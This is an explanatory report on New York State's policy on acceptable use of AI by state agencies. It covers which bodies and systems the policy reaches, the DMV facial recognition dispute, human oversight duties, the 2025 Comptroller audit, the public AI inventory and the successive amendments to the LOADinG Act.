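# New York State's Policy on Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies (NYS-P24-001)

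## What the policy is and how to decide whether a system is covered

New York State's policy *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (NYS-P24-001) sets the conditions under which state government bodies may use artificial intelligence (AI). The New York State Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) issued the policy in January 2024 and has revised it twice. It was the first AI policy for all of state government, and Governor Kathy Hochul ordered it as part of the 2024 State of the State agenda, according to ECOS's *Catching the AI Wave* (2024), a one-page briefing for a meeting of state environmental agencies. Private AI, a company that sells software for removing personal data, summarized the first version's purpose as helping agencies innovate and work more efficiently with AI while protecting privacy, managing risks and staying accountable.

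ITS is part of the executive department, and its director serves as the state's chief technology officer, under section 102 of the State Technology Law (the New York State Senate's *Office of information technology services; director, organization and employees* (2014)). Section 103 gives ITS the authority to issue the policy (the New York State Senate's *Functions, powers and duties of the office* (2024)). Subdivision 10 allows ITS to "establish statewide technology policies", including ones on security and preferred technology standards. Other subdivisions let ITS review agencies' technology purchases and evaluate some of their technology activities. None of these subdivisions mentions AI, so the policy is based on a general power over government technology.

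Whether an agency complied in the past depends on which version of the policy was in force. The first version took effect on January 8, 2024, according to Private AI. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, Zou's (2026) investigation for the news site New York Focus, reports that ITS revised the policy in March 2025, in response to findings by the State Comptroller, and again in June 2026. The Comptroller published the audit containing those findings in April 2025, after the first revision. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* gives the audit period as January 2019 through November 2024, so the auditors judged agencies against the January 2024 version, and the audit's disputes over coverage also concern that version.

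The best guide to the definition's exact wording is section 103-e of the State Technology Law, in force since July 1, 2025, which requires ITS to keep a public inventory of state agencies' AI systems. The definitions in this section, the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*, govern only the inventory, but their core clause matches word for word the definition that ECOS quoted from the policy in 2024.

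The agency decides, at least in the first instance, whether a system is covered. NYPPL, a blog on public personnel law, reprinted the Comptroller's account of the audit as *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a series* (2025). According to that account, ITS officials told auditors that they learn of an AI system when an agency asks to buy something or asks for support. The agency is responsible for determining whether it has an AI system and must follow the policy. Its officials have to decide, in order, whether the policy binds the agency, whether the tool is AI, and whether its use directly impacts the public.

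### Does the policy bind the body?

It is easy to tell whether the policy covers an ordinary department. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 101* (2024) defines "state agency" as any department, board, bureau, commission, division, office, council, committee or officer of the state, but not the legislature or the judiciary. The policy therefore covers the Department of Motor Vehicles and the State Police, but not a tool that the courts use to manage their own calendars.

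It is harder to tell whether the policy covers public authorities, which are public corporations that the state sets up to run particular services. One example is the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which operates New York City's subways and buses. Until June 2026, the policy required "state entities" to report to the inventory. The June revision narrowed this to "state agencies", and ITS has not clarified whether bodies like the MTA must report, according to Zou. The inventory's catalog entry on NY Open Data, *NYS AI Systems Inventory*, uses the older, wider term and describes the contents as systems that "New York State entities" use.

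The statute's wording suggests that a public authority is not a "state agency" for the inventory. Section 103 lists public authorities, public benefit corporations, municipalities and units of the state and city universities as bodies that ITS may serve by agreement, in a subdivision separate from those about state agencies. Section 102 also names "any public authority" separately from the agencies of the state. The wording does not settle whether the rest of the policy binds an authority as a state entity, so a lawyer for an authority would be wise to get the answer from ITS in writing.

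The policy mostly does not cover local government. Zou reports that the reporting mandate applies to some local bodies that work closely with state agencies, such as county social services departments. Onondaga County's spokesperson said the county did not take part in the 2025 round but plans to join the next one. State money alone does not seem to make the policy apply to a local body. The Division of Criminal Justice Services funds police technology for counties through a grant program called LETECH, and its spokesperson, Aaron Cagwin, told Zou that the division does not currently track or evaluate how grant recipients use AI. A county police force that buys license plate readers with such a grant therefore seems not to be covered, unlike a contractor working for a state department.

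The policy covers contractors. According to Private AI's summary, the January 2024 version applied to employees and third parties, including contractors and consultants, who used or accessed IT resources for which the state body was responsible, even if an outside company hosted them. Coverage depends on whether the agency is responsible for the system, so moving a tool to a vendor's servers does not take it out of scope.

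The Office for the Aging, one of the agencies in the audit, gives older people a voice-activated AI companion that starts conversations and remembers what users say. The vendor owns the recordings and performance data. According to *Comptroller*, a report by the Albany television station WRGB, the office first said that it had not known of the policy and that the policy did not apply to its use of AI. The auditors disagreed, and the office then agreed to act on their recommendations. The policy appears to apply because the office chose the product and distributes it as a public service. The office's mistake is understandable, since its staff do not operate the device and it does not run on office computers.

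### Is the tool AI?

Under section 103-e, an AI system must first be a "machine-based system" that works toward "human-defined objectives". This clause does not require the system to learn as it goes, act on its own initiative or resemble human thought.

The system must be able to make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", and any one of the three is enough. A fraud score is a prediction even if the caseworker may ignore it, so an agency cannot exclude a tool from the definition because an employee makes the final decision. The outputs must also influence "real or virtual environments", and a change to a website or a case file is enough.

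Under the statute, such systems use inputs from machines and people to "perceive" an environment, "abstract such perceptions into models" through automated analysis, and use the model "to formulate options for information or action". A tool that checks identity documents fits each part of this description. It receives a scanned license, turns the image into measurements, compares them with patterns it has derived from other documents, and reports that the license is probably genuine or probably forged.

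The law lists machine learning, large language models, natural language processing (software that handles ordinary human language), computer vision (software that extracts information from images) and generative AI. The list is open-ended. An agency whose product is one of these types will have a hard time arguing that it is not AI.

Basic calculations, basic automation and "pre-recorded rule-based conditional logic response systems with predefined triggers" (the law's term) are not covered. In the last kind, a known event sets off an action that someone fixed in advance, and the law's own example is If This Then That software. A spreadsheet that totals invoices would be a basic calculation. An email system that acknowledges every application with the same message follows a fixed rule, as does a telephone menu that sends callers who press 2 to the licensing desk. A chatbot that interprets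 a caller's free-form question does not, because nobody wrote down beforehand what it should do with each possible sentence.

The section doesn't define "basic", and some systems will be hard to classify. Suppose an agency scores applications by a formula. If staff chose the weights and wrote them down, the exclusion seems to apply. If software derived the weights from thousands of past cases, the agency is using machine learning, however short the formula. The exclusion depends on how a system works, not on how much harm it could do. A rigid set of rules that cuts off someone's benefits can fall outside the definition, while a language model that answers questions about office hours falls within it and could be excluded only by the public-impact test.

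### Facial recognition at the Department of Motor Vehicles

The best-documented dispute over the definition concerns software that compares driver's license photographs to detect identity fraud. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has used it since 2010, according to Zou and Biometric Update's *New York State DMV upgrades facial recognition software*, or since 2008, according to WRGB. Biometric Update reported that after the DMV introduced the software, state police arrested more than 3,600 people for possessing more than one license.

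The DMV had an AI governance committee and internal policies on assessing AI risks, and it was the only one of the four audited agencies with a policy requiring periodic reviews of its systems. Tina Kim, the deputy comptroller who discussed the audit with WRGB, called the DMV's program "probably the best program that we saw". But the department had written its own definition of AI, and facial recognition did not meet it, so the DMV exempted the software from its AI controls.

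The DMV exempted its software without consulting ITS, according to the Comptroller's account in NYPPL. The exemption contradicted ITS's general definition, though Government Technology described it as contrary to a determination by ITS, which could suggest that ITS had ruled on the software. The auditors held that the definition explicitly covers a system that uses computer vision and makes recommendations from what it detects, and that the DMV's software is such a system.

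In its response to the audit, the DMV argued that facial recognition fell outside the definition of AI. It generally disagreed with the findings but accepted the recommendations, one of which was to review the software with ITS. It also objected to criticism of its testing, citing documented procedures for training, testing and monitoring a different product, its Document AI system. State Comptroller DiNapoli (2025) later wrote in a newspaper commentary, *New York State needs better oversight of government Artificial Intelligence [AI] systems*, that one agency "said it wasn't using AI" because it did not think facial recognition counted. If that agency is the DMV, as the description suggests, the sentence is too harsh, because the DMV had given auditors an informal list of its AI systems and its disagreement was about one system.

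Published accounts report the DMV's conclusion but not its reasoning. Two possible arguments for it are weak: that the software only calculates how closely the measurements of two faces agree, and that the department was doing this long before any AI policy existed. The policy exempts only *basic* calculations, and turning a photograph of a face into comparable measurements is a textbook use of computer vision. According to Private AI's summary, the policy also covered existing technologies, so the software's age doesn't exempt it. A possible match sent to an investigator is also a recommendation in the ordinary sense of the word. And if each agency could adopt a narrower definition than the statewide one, any agency could avoid the policy.

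So the auditors seem to have the stronger argument, but the DMV has not publicly changed its position. The state's first inventory, from December 2025, lists two DMV tools, one for verifying documents and one for translating forms. It does not list the facial recognition software, and the DMV did not answer Zou's questions about the software. The omission does not prove that the software is still exempt, because agencies may ask ITS to withhold a system from the public list for privacy or safety reasons.

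### The Department of Transportation's unsettled case

The Department of Transportation (DOT) accepted ITS's definition, but the auditors lacked the facts to apply it to one system under review. The vendor said that it used AI for other clients but that the version it was implementing for DOT did not include any. The auditors could not confirm or refute this, so they left the question open and recommended that DOT discuss it with ITS.

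The DMV's case could be decided from the definition because everyone knew roughly what the software did, but deciding DOT's case also required facts about the software. An official has to classify the system as the agency has it, with whatever features the vendor has switched on, and can't identify those features from the product's name or marketing. The official needs a written account from the vendor of which functions are active and how they produce their outputs. The classification may soon become outdated, since the vendor can activate a dormant feature in a later update.

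### Does its use directly impact the public?

An AI tool used by a state agency must also directly impact the public to be covered. Under the New York State Senate's text of section 103-e, a system does this if using it would "control, have a material impact on, or meaningfully influence" the result of activities affecting people's safety, welfare or rights. Meaningful influence is the weakest of the three, so a system can qualify without controlling or materially affecting the result.

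The section gives examples:

- assessments or decisions about individuals in law enforcement, housing, hiring and employment, finance, education or health care
- decisions about access to government benefits or about child welfare
- the functioning of emergency services or critical infrastructure

This list is open-ended too. The DMV's facial recognition meets the test without difficulty, since it helps police decide whom to arrest.

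Whether a system is covered depends on how it is used, so the same product can be covered in one office but not in another. A language model that tidies the minutes of a staff meeting doesn't influence anyone's rights, but the same model may well do so if a benefits office uses it to summarize applicants' files for the person who decides on them.

It is unclear where this test belongs in the policy. Section 103-e makes it part of the definition of an AI system, and Zou describes the state's definition in the same way. On that reading, the policy does not cover a tool that has no direct impact on the public. But the definition that ECOS quoted from the January 2024 version ends at "real or virtual environments" and does not mention the public. An auditor reviewing conduct in 2024 should therefore be cautious about excusing an agency because its tool was internal.

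The test is hardest to apply to internal tools. A note accompanying the first inventory said that it left out "back-office or purely internal AI tools". Clara Langevin, who manages AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Zou that agencies could have difficulty interpreting the state's guidance. Langevin said that some seemingly routine internal uses "could reasonably be considered to affect the public", such as ranking grant or permit applications, flagging cases for investigation, and helping to triage child welfare cases. Langevin warned that without more guidance or examples, agencies could reach different conclusions about the same kind of system.

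The statutory wording supports this criticism. It doesn't depend on whether the public sees or uses the tool. It lists child welfare by name, and a program that selects people for investigation will often be making an assessment in a law enforcement context. Permits and grants are less certain, but an application that software ranks last may wait for months or miss out on funding, which is an outcome. "Purely internal" is a safe description only if the tool's output is never used in a decision about someone outside the agency. "Back-office" is a worse guide because it describes where the software runs, and many government decisions are made in back offices.

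Agencies seem to interpret the test differently. The Department of State reported using Google Translate on its forms, which influences outcomes only indirectly, if at all. The DMV's software is far more consequential but is missing from the same list.

ITS has not answered Langevin's point directly. Its spokesperson, Scott Reif, told Zou that the office had recently given agencies more documentation and training to improve future reporting. He did not describe either, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include the examples that Langevin wants. Reif also defended the state's "extraordinary record" on safe and transparent AI and said that ITS takes its responsibility "very seriously". The office did not respond to a request for comment on the June 2026 changes.

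ITS sometimes decides whether a system is covered. Cagwin said that ITS had determined that the Division of Criminal Justice Services "did not employ any technology products that met the state's definition of AI", although the division maintains criminal intelligence hubs that draw on data from police devices across the state. Cagwin did not explain how ITS had reached that view, so the determination is little help to other agencies with similar systems. An official who is unsure about a system can ask ITS for a determination, and it would be wise to keep the reasons on file with the answer.

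## What an agency must do before and during use

The policy sets some expectations for agencies to meet before they launch a covered system and others that last as long as the system runs. Not all of them are binding. Private AI's summary of the January 2024 version describes human oversight as a "must" but fairness, equity, explainability and transparency as a "should". A briefing by the law firm Manatt, *New York Announces Two Major Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, lists all of these as things that any state use of AI must include. An auditor who relied on that list could fault an agency for not following a recommendation.

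An agency that can't comply with a mandatory term must file a formal request for an exception, according to Werner's (2024) post for the AI auditing firm BABL AI, *New York State Unveils Comprehensive AI Guidelines*. An agency that lacks a mandatory safeguard and hasn't filed a request has a compliance problem, whatever its reasons.

Lin (2024), in *New York's AI Policy Falls Short On Surveillance*, describes the January 2024 version as narrower in scope than ECOS's quotation of the definition suggests. Lin says the duties already applied only to systems that could "directly impact the public". They did not bind public authorities such as the MTA, though ITS encouraged those authorities to adopt them.

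### Approval and an Information Owner

An agency's operational, legal and ethics leaders must approve the adoption of an AI system, according to ECOS. The obvious evidence is a dated approval from each of them that names the system and its use. Approval to tidy meeting minutes with a language model should not cover summarizing benefit applications with the same product.

Each system must also have an Information Owner, the person or unit that the agency makes responsible for it. To check that the owner actually oversees the system, an auditor might ask how often it makes mistakes and who can switch it off. When a vendor runs the system, the owner can answer only if the contract gives the agency a right to that information.

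### The risk assessment

The agency must assess the risks of every covered system, including systems it already used when the policy took effect. The policy, as quoted by Lin, requires it to evaluate "all security, privacy, legal, reputational, and competency risks." Competency presumably means whether the system and its operators can do the task well enough.

According to Lin, these assessments must follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which is otherwise voluntary. The framework treats an AI system as partly technical and partly social, so the risk depends on who uses the software and for what. The agency therefore has to assess its own use of the system, with its own staff and the people they serve, rather than rely only on a vendor's general safety report.

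Lin mainly criticizes the policy for not setting a risk tolerance. Under the NIST AI RMF, development and deployment should stop when a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", but the policy does not define "unacceptable" or specify what an agency should do at that point. An agency could list serious harms in its assessment, propose some mitigation for each, and launch anyway. A single threshold that suited both a translation tool and a police database would be hard to write, but an agency can set its own. A convincing assessment would be written before launch and specify what result, such as a particular error rate, would make the agency stop.

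In June 2026 ITS revised the policy to require agencies to assess risks largely on their own, and removed a provision that would have required certain agencies, including the Department of Labor, to do so together with ITS, Zou reports. ITS officials had already told the Comptroller's auditors that state entities were responsible for their own reviews and risk assessments. At a budget hearing in February 2026, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez asked ITS's director, Dru Rai, about the Labor Department's use of Eightfold, an AI hiring platform. Rai replied, "We are there to help, but they are responsible for taking the risk."

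Eightfold faces a lawsuit over potentially illegal screening practices. The Labor Department told Zou that it had completed a risk assessment to ensure the platform complies with the policy. It did not say whether it had taken extra precautions or received direction from ITS because of the lawsuit.

ITS's view has some merit, since an agency knows its own programs and can't pass responsibility for them to a technology office. But an agency that wants a product isn't a neutral judge of its risks, and the audit found that ITS had no way to ensure that agencies did their assessments, or did them properly. A joint assessment would have involved someone from outside the agency, at least for the agencies that the old provision named.

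### Human oversight and the ban on automated final decisions

The policy's firmest requirement is that a person oversee any system that makes decisions affecting the public. Lin reports that a person must also give final approval. The policy bans systems from making final decisions on their own. Software may still recommend a decision, so the outcome depends largely on what the employee does with the recommendation.

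In an invented example, a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. It buys a tool that catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The tool is right about 180 of the claims it flags and wrong about 490, so a flagged claim has only a 27% chance of being fraudulent. The vendor could still truthfully advertise accuracy of almost 95%, because the tool classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 claims correctly. (A tool that never flagged anything would score 98%.)

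A reviewer who does the job properly will overturn nearly three in four flags. If reviewers uphold 600 of the 670 flags, at least 420 honest people lose their claims, even though an employee approved every decision. Reviewers need evidence other than the tool's score, authority to disagree with it, and time. At 20 minutes a file, the 670 reviews take about 223 hours. The office could show that the oversight was real by logging each recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it.

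The 9,330 unflagged claims are also a problem if the office pays them without an employee reviewing them, because the software has then arguably made the final decision on each one. ECOS and Private AI both report the ban without mentioning an exception for decisions in the claimant's favor. An office that works this way should ask ITS whether the ban applies.

### Fairness and explainability

The January 2024 version of the policy recommends fairness and explainability but does not require them. The Comptroller's auditors found only two sentences on managing bias in its eight pages. According to the Comptroller's announcement in NYPPL, those sentences did not address the data used to set up a system or the monitoring of systems already in use.

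In the invented benefits office, a bias check would compare the rate of wrong flags between groups of honest claimants. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,800 honest claimants applied in a language other than English, and the tool wrongly flagged 200 of them, or 10%, and 290 of the other 7,800, or 3.7%. The overall rate would still be 5%, so the office would miss the difference unless it calculated the rate for each group.

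This check depends on good human review. If reviewers uphold the flags without investigating, the office will record honest claimants as fraudsters, and the data won't show the tool's errors. The office must also record the characteristic it wants to compare, which can conflict with advice to collect as little personal data as possible.

Explainability matters for a similar reason. A reviewer who sees only a score of 87 has little to investigate, but can check the address if the tool shows that a mismatched address contributed to the score. An agency that ignores the advice on explainability may therefore find it hard to meet the binding duty of oversight.

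### Disclosure, privacy and security

Transparency in general is also advice, but one form of it appears to be binding. Lin reports that the policy's list of unacceptable uses includes deploying an AI chatbot without disclosing that it isn't human. Werner (2024), in *What is the Impact of New York State's Latest AI Initiative?*, also includes public disclosure when AI systems interact directly with citizens. An agency can prove it made this disclosure by keeping dated copies of the chatbot's greeting in every language it offers. Neither account mentions a duty to tell claimants that software flagged their files.

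The sources disagree about whether the policy requires privacy controls. Private AI reports that agencies must develop policies and controls for personally identifiable, confidential or sensitive information, while Lin describes this as a recommendation. Private AI sells privacy software, so it has a commercial interest in a strict reading, but an agency that relied on Lin's reading and had no controls at all would be taking a considerable risk.

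They mostly agree that the individual controls are not compulsory. Private AI presents them as examples: a privacy impact assessment, data minimization (processing only what the task needs), retention settings that meet federal and state standards, accuracy checks on inputs and outputs, disposal of data after use, and some control for the people the data describes. The completed impact assessment and the system's actual retention settings would be better evidence than a general privacy statement.

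The policy's wording is firmer on security. Agencies must follow information security policies and standards, including those on encryption and pseudonymization, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes.

### Records and periodic checks

According to Private AI, agencies must document an AI system's outcomes, decisions and methods, and reassess systems and retrain as the technology changes. Werner says they must also routinely audit outputs, decision methods and governance. DiNapoli, describing the policy after its March 2025 revision, also lists checking a system's performance among agencies' duties.

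None of these accounts gives an interval. A yearly review might suit a stable tool, but a vendor's update can suddenly change a system's behavior, so it makes sense to also test after each significant update. The evidence would be dated test results, the version tested, and a note of what the agency changed as a result. DiNapoli has argued that the vendor should not be the only one to test a system, and reported that one agency had never tested the accuracy of the voice biometric software it used to verify people's identities.

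### Generative AI and AI Pro

The policy holds generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, to the same duties as other AI and adds some limits. Lin reports that agencies may not use generative tools to deceive the public, or to create content without determining whether the input data infringes intellectual property. Private AI reports that the rule on copyrighted inputs is flexible, requiring agencies to "confer with their counsel's office" because the law is still developing.

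The most important limit in daily work is that staff may not enter personally identifiable, confidential or sensitive information into a system that uses it "to build upon its model" or may disclose it to an unauthorized recipient. Private AI considers this a significant constraint because models can memorize training data and later reproduce it.

The Comptroller's auditors found the guidance on confidential information "conflicting and confusing". This is probably partly because the policy calls for controls on using such information, which implies that some use is allowed, but whether a particular use is allowed depends on what the vendor does with the data. An employee typing into a chat window can't see what the vendor does, so the agency has to read the contract and give staff a list of approved tools and the kinds of data each may receive.

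Since April 2026 the tools on offer have included AI Pro, a generative AI assistant that ITS developed and that runs on Google's Gemini models. Governor Hochul extended the training to all state workers and the tool to the 50 or more agencies and entities that ITS supports, according to the announcement in NYPPL's *Artificial Intelligence [AI] education and training now available* (2026). StateScoop's *New York scales up AI tool, training resources to entire state government* is less exact, reporting that both went to the whole workforce of more than 100,000 employees.

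The extension followed a pilot in fall 2025 with more than 1,200 participants at eight agencies, including the Department of Health and the Division of Human Rights. Participants entered over 170,000 prompts, or roughly 140 each, for tasks such as drafting policy briefs and summarizing long reports. In a survey afterwards, 75% said the tool saved them time and 86% wanted to keep it. Confidence in using generative AI rose by 36%, and 87% of participants had no previous training. The survey results are self-reported and don't measure whether AI Pro's summaries were correct.

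The announcement describes AI Pro as secure, but Sofi (2026), in *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance*, objects that the public rollout linked to no terms limiting what Google can do with prompts or specifying where the data stays. New York's standard contract clauses for outside AI vendors, Appendix C-AI, bar vendors from training on state data and let the state demand independent audits. Sofi found nothing in the public material on whether those clauses apply to the Google arrangement. They may well apply, or the state may have negotiated something stricter. An agency should get the terms from ITS before it tells staff whether they may put confidential files into AI Pro.

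Agencies that choose AI Pro must take training in responsible use. Sofi argues that states should instead require each employee to complete training before getting access, which would also be easier to audit because a log could list each person's training and first-prompt dates.

### What the 2025 audit found

The Comptroller's April 2025 audit is the most detailed evidence of how agencies carried out these duties. Besides ITS, it covered the DMV, the DOT, the Office for the Aging and the Department of Corrections and Community Supervision. The policy had existed for less than eleven months when the audit period ended in November 2024, so some of the gaps may reflect how little time the agencies had. Four agencies are also too few to show how common each failing was across the state.

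The Office for the Aging, the corrections department and the DOT, however, had no in-house policies or specific procedures for authorizing, developing or using AI, and no formal requirements for human oversight. The DOT was piloting three AI systems, but its AI working group, which first met in June 2024, had not issued any formal policies. The DMV had policies on risk but no specific procedures to ensure that staff followed them. None of the four agencies had periodically reviewed its systems for accuracy, reliability and bias. All had trained staff to use their systems, but none had covered the risk of inaccurate or biased results.

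*State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025), a report by the local news site FingerLakes1, noted that the policy lacked enforcement mechanisms. An agency could skip a duty without anyone at ITS finding out.

The corrections department uses AI to monitor incarcerated people's phone calls and check that they make only authorized ones. Its contract with the vendor protects the data fairly well, because the department owns the recordings and the vendor may not use or share the information without the department's consent. But the department had no plan for addressing the system's risks, and the contract did not address bias. The vendor explained to auditors how it reduces bias, but they could not tell whether those efforts worked because the department did not measure the system's error rates.

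An investigator who receives an alert but doesn't know the error rate can't tell whether such alerts are usually right or, as in the invented benefits office, usually wrong. Even if a person makes every final decision, a false alert can expose someone to an unnecessary investigation. The department could estimate the error rate by having staff listen to a random sample of flagged and unflagged calls, record which ones broke the rules, and compare the results by language or accent. It already owns the recordings, so it would mainly need staff time.

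The Office for the Aging is hardly involved with its companion device once it reaches a user's home. The policy requires the office to provide human oversight, but the auditors found that the only human overseeing the device was the user. Officials told the auditors that the quality of the device's conversations was open to interpretation, depending on each user's experience. They also considered the vendor responsible for accurate and appropriate responses, but the contract did not include that duty and the office did not check.

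The office could reasonably apply lighter oversight to a companion, since it decides nothing about anyone's benefits and users who dislike it can turn it off. But the office should not leave oversight to users, because an older person who lives alone can judge whether a conversation is pleasant but may not recognize bad advice about medication. Staff could review a sample of conversations with users' consent, and the contract could require the vendor to report harmful responses.

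The office did give auditors satisfaction surveys, which reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among people using the device in 2023. This is encouraging but weak evidence of the device's effect, since people who gave up on it may be less likely to answer. The surveys also don't test whether the device's responses were accurate or safe.

Officials also did not know whether the vendor, which owned the device's data, could use that data to build or improve other products. DiNapoli warned that an agency in this position could lose the ability to delete the data, and that a vendor could sell it without the agency's consent. If the vendor trained a model on users' private conversations, the office could also be in breach of the policy's limit on confidential data.

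The audit made seven recommendations. Those for ITS included adding guidance on AI adoption to the policy, helping agencies use AI responsibly, and providing training. The audit recommended that the agencies create governance structures and policies and coordinate with ITS. ITS replied that it was reviewing the recommendations, considering improvements, and preparing training materials. The Office for the Aging, the corrections department, and the DOT generally agreed and promised to set up governance and consult ITS. The DMV accepted the recommendations but not most of the findings.

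ITS has since revised the policy and expanded training. Its spokesperson told Government Technology that Shreya Amin, the state's first chief AI officer, was building a governance framework. The June 2026 revision is less consistent with the advice to work more closely with agencies, since it removed the requirement for joint risk assessments. DiNapoli also planned to propose a bill requiring regular, independent audits of agencies' AI governance and systems.

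## Reporting AI systems to the public inventory

State agencies must report each AI system that directly impacts the public to ITS, which publishes the list every December 30. The policy created this duty, but according to Zou, agencies started reporting only in March 2025, more than a year after the policy took effect. The next month, DiNapoli summed up the audit by saying that the state had "no inventory of what AI the state is using" (Bay News 9, *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI*, 2025).

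By then the legislature had written the inventory into section 103-e of the State Technology Law, through an act that Hochul signed on February 14, 2025. The section has no expiry date. ITS can rewrite the policy, as it did in June 2026, but only the legislature can abolish the inventory.

### What to submit, and when

Under section 103-e, as published by the New York State Senate, ITS issues guidance on what agencies must submit, which must include each system's purpose and uses. According to NY Open Data, the published list gives the agency, vendor, product, main AI capability, and a description of the system's purpose and use. It has no column for error rates or for whether the agency did a risk assessment.

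Agencies must submit their entries at least 60 days before publication, which means by October 31. ITS posts the inventory on the state's open data website and sends a copy to the governor and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. The section doesn't require updates between rounds, so a system that an agency launches in November 2026 may not appear until December 2027.

ITS may withhold "certain information" if disclosing it would jeopardize the security of information technology or if article 6 of the Public Officers Law, the state's freedom of information law, allows it to be withheld. An agency may request this, but under the statute ITS makes the decision. Because the exemption covers only disclosure, an agency with a sensitive system should still report it by the deadline, along with its request, and keep copies of both.

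### The LOADinG Act's four enactments

Section 103-e is part of the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act), which State Senator Gonzalez introduced in 2023. The legislature has since rewritten the act three times. Two of the rewrites were chapter amendments, which in New York are bills that change a newly signed law on terms the governor and legislative leaders agreed to beforehand.

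| Signed | Human review and impact assessments | Disclosure | Job protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 21, 2024 (chapter 674) | Required of state agencies from December 2025 | One report to the legislature on existing systems | Cover state employees, and bar giving future duties to software |
| February 14, 2025 (chapter 96) | Repealed | AI inventory, and yearly lists of employment tools | Kept until July 2028, without the bar on future duties |
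| December 19, 2025 (chapter 711) | Restored for state and local bodies from December 2026 | Second inventory, and yearly lists of all automated decision-making tools | Extended to school districts and public universities |
| February 13, 2026 (chapter 86) | Repealed | Second inventory and wider lists repealed; local bodies and universities list employment tools if feasible | Extended to counties, cities, towns and villages |

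The New York State Senate's original bill, the *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act* (2023), contained duties that were stricter than the policy but never took effect. It would have barred agencies from using or buying automated systems for certain functions without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Those functions included delivering public benefits and anything that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare. Reviewers would have needed to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to change its decisions.

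Agencies also had to assess a system's impact before using it, before any material change, and at least every two years. They had to test for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and foreseeable misuse, and publish the results. If an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system, which the policy does not require.

The December 2025 act brought back the impact assessments almost word for word in a new Article 5 of the State Technology Law (New York State Assembly, 2025). It restored human review only as part of the assessment process and left out the original ban on unreviewed systems. Article 5 was due to take effect on December 19, 2026, but the legislature repealed it ten months before that date.

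News coverage of the first signing can easily mislead officials. *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI* (Justin, 2024) described regular impact assessments as a coming requirement. This was correct for the bill Hochul had just signed but out of date within two months. The repeals did not change the policy's own requirements for human oversight and risk assessment, so agencies must still meet those.

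### Is section 103-f still in force?

Section 103-f required the second inventory, which covered automated decision-making tools. The New York State Senate's *Automated decision-making tool inventory* still shows that section in its February 27, 2026 revision, with the note "Repealed July 1, 2028". A reader could reasonably conclude that agencies must send ITS a second report each year until then.

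They almost certainly don't. Section 2 of the February 2026 act, in the New York State Senate's (2026) text of bill S8831, repeals section 103-f. Section 18, the effective-date clause, makes the repeal take effect "on the same date and in the same manner" as the December 2025 act. Most of that act, including section 103-f, took effect when Hochul signed it, so the repeal applies from December 19, 2025.

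The 2028 date comes from section 17 of S8831, which makes the whole December 2025 act expire on July 1, 2028. That expiry matters for the surviving parts, such as the job protections for school employees. Whoever annotated the website seems to have applied that date to section 103-f too, overlooking its specific repeal. Even if the repeal lapsed in 2028, the act that created section 103-f would lapse on the same day.

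The Senate's website is also inconsistent. Its contents list for the article, *Office of Information Technology Services*, has the same revision date but includes only one section 103-f, on cybersecurity training, even though it lists both sections numbered 103-c. PolicyRisk (2026), a legislation tracker, and the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* both treat the second inventory as repealed.

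Section 103-f could hardly have worked during the eight weeks before Hochul signed its repeal. When the section took effect, the deadline for submissions had already passed and the inventory was due in 11 days. The section also took its definition of a tool from Article 5, which was not yet in force. An auditor should not fault an agency for filing nothing under Section 103-f.

### The duties that remain

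Besides reporting to ITS, a state agency must publish a list of its automated employment decision-making tools on its own website by December 30 each year. The list must describe each tool, its purpose, and when the agency began using it. According to the New York State Assembly's text, the February 2025 act limits the definition of these tools to software that "materially" automates or replaces human decisions about matters such as hiring, pay, discipline and promotion. The original definition also covered software that only supported decisions.

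The two lists can therefore differ. Suppose an agency uses software to rank job applicants, and a manager interviews the top 20 and chooses one. The ranking meaningfully influences hiring, so the system belongs in the inventory. It also belongs on the agency's own list if the ranking materially replaces the manager's judgment, which it probably does for applicants ranked below 20th, because nobody considers them.

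The job protections bar agencies from using AI systems in ways that cause layoffs or cuts in regular hours, wages or benefits. They also bar agencies from transferring employees' existing duties to an AI system, which could rule out a new tool even if nobody loses pay. These protections use section 103-e's definition of an AI system, including the public-impact test, so an agency that lists a tool in the inventory will find it hard to argue later that the protections don't apply to it. This gives agencies a reason to leave out tools that may not meet the definition, though there is no evidence that any agency has done so.

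### An accountability law or a job-protection law?

The sponsors presented the original bill as a framework for accountability, transparency and human oversight, according to the Manhattan Institute. Gonzalez told Zou that Hochul had watered down the transparency provisions. Gonzalez also sponsored the amendments that removed them, but a sponsor may have to accept a chapter amendment to get a bill signed. When Hochul approved the first act, she wrote that changes were "necessary to ensure regulation of automated decision-making systems is done appropriately", Justin reported. The sponsor's memorandum for the February 2025 act justified the changes on the grounds that some of the original provisions were unnecessarily burdensome.

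Gonzalez objects in particular that the state may redact details from the public inventory. The original act had no public inventory, and it let agencies redact their published assessments, but it required them to publish an explanation of how they had decided to do so. Section 103-e does not require an explanation, so the objection has some force.

The unions valued the act largely for its effect on jobs. The Professional Staff Congress, which represents staff at the City University of New York, said it had worked with the state teachers' union and lawmakers on the wording of the expansion, and that the law would protect jobs at the university. The Public Employees Federation (2025), writing for 54,000 state workers, urged Hochul to sign the expansion, noting that it covered local governments, school districts and public universities. The state AFL-CIO praised the act's transparency and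 protections for workers.

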